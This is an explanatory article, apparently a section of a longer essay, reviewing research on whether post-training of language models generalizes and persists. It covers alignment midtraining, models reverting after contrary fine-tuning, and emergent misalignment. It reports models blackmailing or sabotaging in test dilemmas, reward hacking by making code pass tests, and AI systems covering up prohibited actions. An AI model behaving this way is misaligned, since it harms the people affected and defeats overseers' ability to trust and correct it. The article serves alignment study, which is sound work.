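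The type of post-training matters too. In a model with 26 billion weights, learning about the charter increased charter-following by about 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only about 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed results with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made all the models more willing to blackmail someone, and midtraining on a constitution reduced this willingness. But other benefits, such as continuing to behave well under pressure from a user, appeared right after midtraining and then faded.

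In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test in which a model learned from Tice's documents and then learned to reason at length before answering. The bad-AI documents made the model less aligned in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the model had learned from good-AI or bad-AI documents.

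Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice's experiment, now says that alignment pretraining is not a complete solution for models that go through commercial post-training. The group is looking for ways to make the early effects last through reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet repeated Minder's comparison of early and late values in a model that then goes through commercial post-training.

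## How far the effects of post-training spread and how long they last

People who call post-training shallow may mean that it changes a model's behavior only in situations like those in the training data, or that later training easily undoes it. Post-training could be shallow in one sense but not the other. A model might refuse dangerous requests only in ordinary chat, yet keep refusing them there after months of training on programming. Or it might be honest in every kind of task but become dishonest after training on a few hundred examples of lying. Researchers measure how far an effect spreads by testing the model in situations unlike its post-training, and how long it lasts by training the model on something else and testing it again.

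### Whether models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that post-training doesn't last. They call language models elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

They start from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it can give likely words short codes. A word to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one-half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Training a model to predict its data is equivalent to training it to compress that data.

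Ji and colleagues treat a model as compressing its pretraining text and its post-training examples together. Its capacity is limited, so it does best overall by fitting the larger set well, even at the expense of the smaller one. They then work out what happens when someone adds a small amount of different text. The model's fit to both earlier sets gets worse, roughly in inverse proportion to their sizes:

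size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of post-training data × loss of fit to it

If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as post-training text, the model's fit to the post-training examples should worsen about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and post-training data to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. Pulling on the pair mostly stretches the weak one.

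The derivation assumes the model fits all its data at once, but post-training comes last, and recent training can have a strong effect. In the experiment with good-AI documents, those added in the last 1% of training changed the base model the most. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular mathematical distribution for the data, which they consider the main weakness of their theory.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning three Llama base models on three datasets and saving a copy of the model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Later copies learned earlier copies' answers more easily than the reverse. Their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers it is learning from, was lower in all 27 comparisons, with a median gap of about 8%. But each later copy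 had developed from the earlier one, so it had recently given much the same answers. The result may show only that models easily relearn their recent behavior, which need not involve pretraining.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples did better at first, but they got worse faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretraining behavior.

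The initial drop was faster in larger models, among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also faster after more pretraining, among copies of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these trends continued, post-training would be most fragile in the largest commercial models. But larger models may learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones. Training on unsafe answers would also make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* therefore shows that a small amount of contrary training can undo fine-tuning, but not that pretraining is the reason.

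### What a reverted model keeps

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduced the rebound in newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Models that had learned to give safe answers quickly returned to their original level of safety when trained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also quickly returned to normal when trained on good advice, so the rebound is not specific to good values.

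*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts Ji's explanation and extends it from whole datasets to single training examples. Huang and colleagues offer a different one, which depends on how varied the model's answers are and not on how much pretraining it had. In the simplest version of their theory, let s be the probability that the model gives a good answer. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the probabilities of particular good answers, given that the answer is good, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the same for bad answers. During further training, the model's existing habits push s up or down in proportion to

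−s × (a₁² + a₂² + …) + (1 − s) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

The new examples also add a push. Suppose that s is 0.9 and that the model has ten equally likely bad answers. If it has only one good answer, such as a stock refusal, the push is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely good answers, the push is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The push away from good answers is about 11 times as strong in the model with only one.

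To test this, Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests using four sets of answers. The first repeated a single sentence, the second used ten stock refusals, the third had ordinary answers written by another model, and the fourth had those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. The more varied the answers, the safer the models became and the more slowly they lost that safety in later training, whether that training used unsafe answers or Alpaca, the set of general tasks.

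Training on general tasks is the better test of persistence, because it does not directly teach the model to be unsafe. But Huang and colleagues had given every model a short round of training on Alpaca before the safety training, so training on Alpaca again afterward may have brought back earlier behavior. Training on an entirely new subject would have been a cleaner test.

They also found that a model can return to its old behavior without losing every trace of its training. They took models whose safety had fallen back to its original level and measured how probable the earlier safe answers were. In Gemma 2 2B models that had received 128 steps of safety training, each token of those answers was still about 25% more probable on average than before that training. With 1,024 steps, it was about 40% more probable. Models with longer safety training also relearned it faster. The same was true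 of training on harmful advice, so a model that seems to have stopped giving such advice may need only a few more bad examples to start again.

Someone who tested only the models' behavior would have concluded that nothing remained of the first round of training. These results come from small models and supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 examples at a time. Huang and colleagues don't know whether their theory holds for commercial models.

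### How brief post-training is

Ji's argument depends on post-training being much smaller than pretraining, so it should weaken as post-training grows. Sutskever got the impression from posts on Twitter that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, also says that AI companies have started to scale up reinforcement learning and use a wider range of tasks.

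Two papers examine how a developer should divide computing power between the stages of training. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best plan gives pretraining the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as total computing power grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits formulas to the results of small training runs so that researchers can predict how well a given split would work. Both papers are about the most efficient split, which may differ from the one companies use.

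It is therefore doubtful that post-training is brief for models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning. In any case, the amount of training data is a poor guide to how deeply it changes a model. One of the most effective datasets in *Teaching Claude Why* had just 3 million tokens, while even the 3-billion-weight models that Minder and colleagues trained were pretrained on more than 160,000 times as much text.

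### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far beyond that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been safety-trained to write insecure code. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

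Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, produced the same effect in models with 32 billion weights by fine-tuning them on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. They also fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. The lowest-rated answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers are very unlikely to teach a model to be malicious, so they more likely weakened some of its earlier safety training. The same weakening may explain part of the effect of the bad datasets.

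Erosion doesn't fully explain the results, because the fine-tuned models had not simply gone back to behaving like the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared them on about 1,400 everyday questions and 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers. Across questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the base model's, so the base model's scores predicted only about 9% of the variance between questions. Most of the fine-tuned models also differed from the base model in their typical score.

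The base model's internal activity predicted the fine-tuned models' scores better than its answers did. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variance in those scores from the model's activity as it processed each question. The post-trained model's activity before the narrow fine-tuning was about as predictive. Pretraining therefore seems to affect where bad behavior spreads, but the narrow dataset also matters, since different datasets produced different patterns from the same starting model.

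The effects of reinforcement learning have spread further in some experiments than in others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's real programming tasks and on documents written for the experiment. The models learned reward hacking, which means getting a reward by cheating, such as by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. They also became misaligned in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment that used only reinforcement learning. That model learned to cheat in some situations and occasionally found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but it showed very little other misbehavior. The documents may explain why MacDiarmid's models changed more, though the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

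### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Kutasov and colleagues wanted good behavior to spread as widely as bad behavior sometimes does. They tested Anthropic's Claude in fictional dilemmas that gave it a chance to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time. The table shows how this rate changed after fine-tuning on different data.

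| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI making the right choice in situations very similar to the test helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons helped much more. Another dataset consisted of conversations in which the user had something to gain by breaking a rule and Claude only offered advice. This data was the least like the test, but it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with less than a twentieth as much text.

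The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, so having the model talk about ethics was evidently not enough. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

A low rate of misbehavior on the dilemmas can also be misleading. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice misbehaved less than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The audit of the experimental models is better evidence, because the two released models also differ in other ways.

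Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before giving it ordinary chat training. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that round were also meant to teach harmless behavior, which makes it a much easier test than months of training on programming.

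*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers further evidence that improvements can spread. The researchers had AI agents devise post-training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

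Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, is less encouraging about Anthropic's training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

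This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best out of many and tests them on a limited set of misbehavior. Post-training can affect behavior in situations very different from the training data, but developers can't yet count on it.

### Safety training that stayed in chat

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Sonnet 4's behavior in the dilemmas to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats with a user. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it did not prepare Sonnet 4 for agentic tasks, in which it acts on its own with tools such as email. They rejected the possibility that some other part of post-training had rewarded bad behavior, because the model's behavior improved during reinforcement learning. They think the model instead fell back on pretraining and continued the dilemma as if it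 were a dramatic story about an AI.

This resembles Harris's claim that children learn separately how to behave in each setting. Even a small change of setting affected Sonnet 4, which behaved worse in a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research when the AI had a name other than Claude. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

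But in Harris's theory, children behave differently outside the home because they learn other habits there, from other children. Sonnet 4 had very little safety training that involved tools, and it does not seem to have learned competing habits for using them. MacDiarmid's models are a closer match because they learned different things in different settings. They learned to cheat on programming tasks, and safety training in chat then made them behave well there while they continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

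Harris also thought that children carry habits from home into the outside world only if the habits prove useful there. The effects of the training on advice carried over to the dilemmas even though the model got no feedback on whether they were useful there.

Developers can do more about such gaps than parents can, because developers can train a model in any setting they can simulate, while parents can't follow a child to school. The training does not have to match the new setting closely. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats and made the accompanying instructions more varied, the model's behavior in the dilemmas improved faster, although none of those chats required the model to use the tools.
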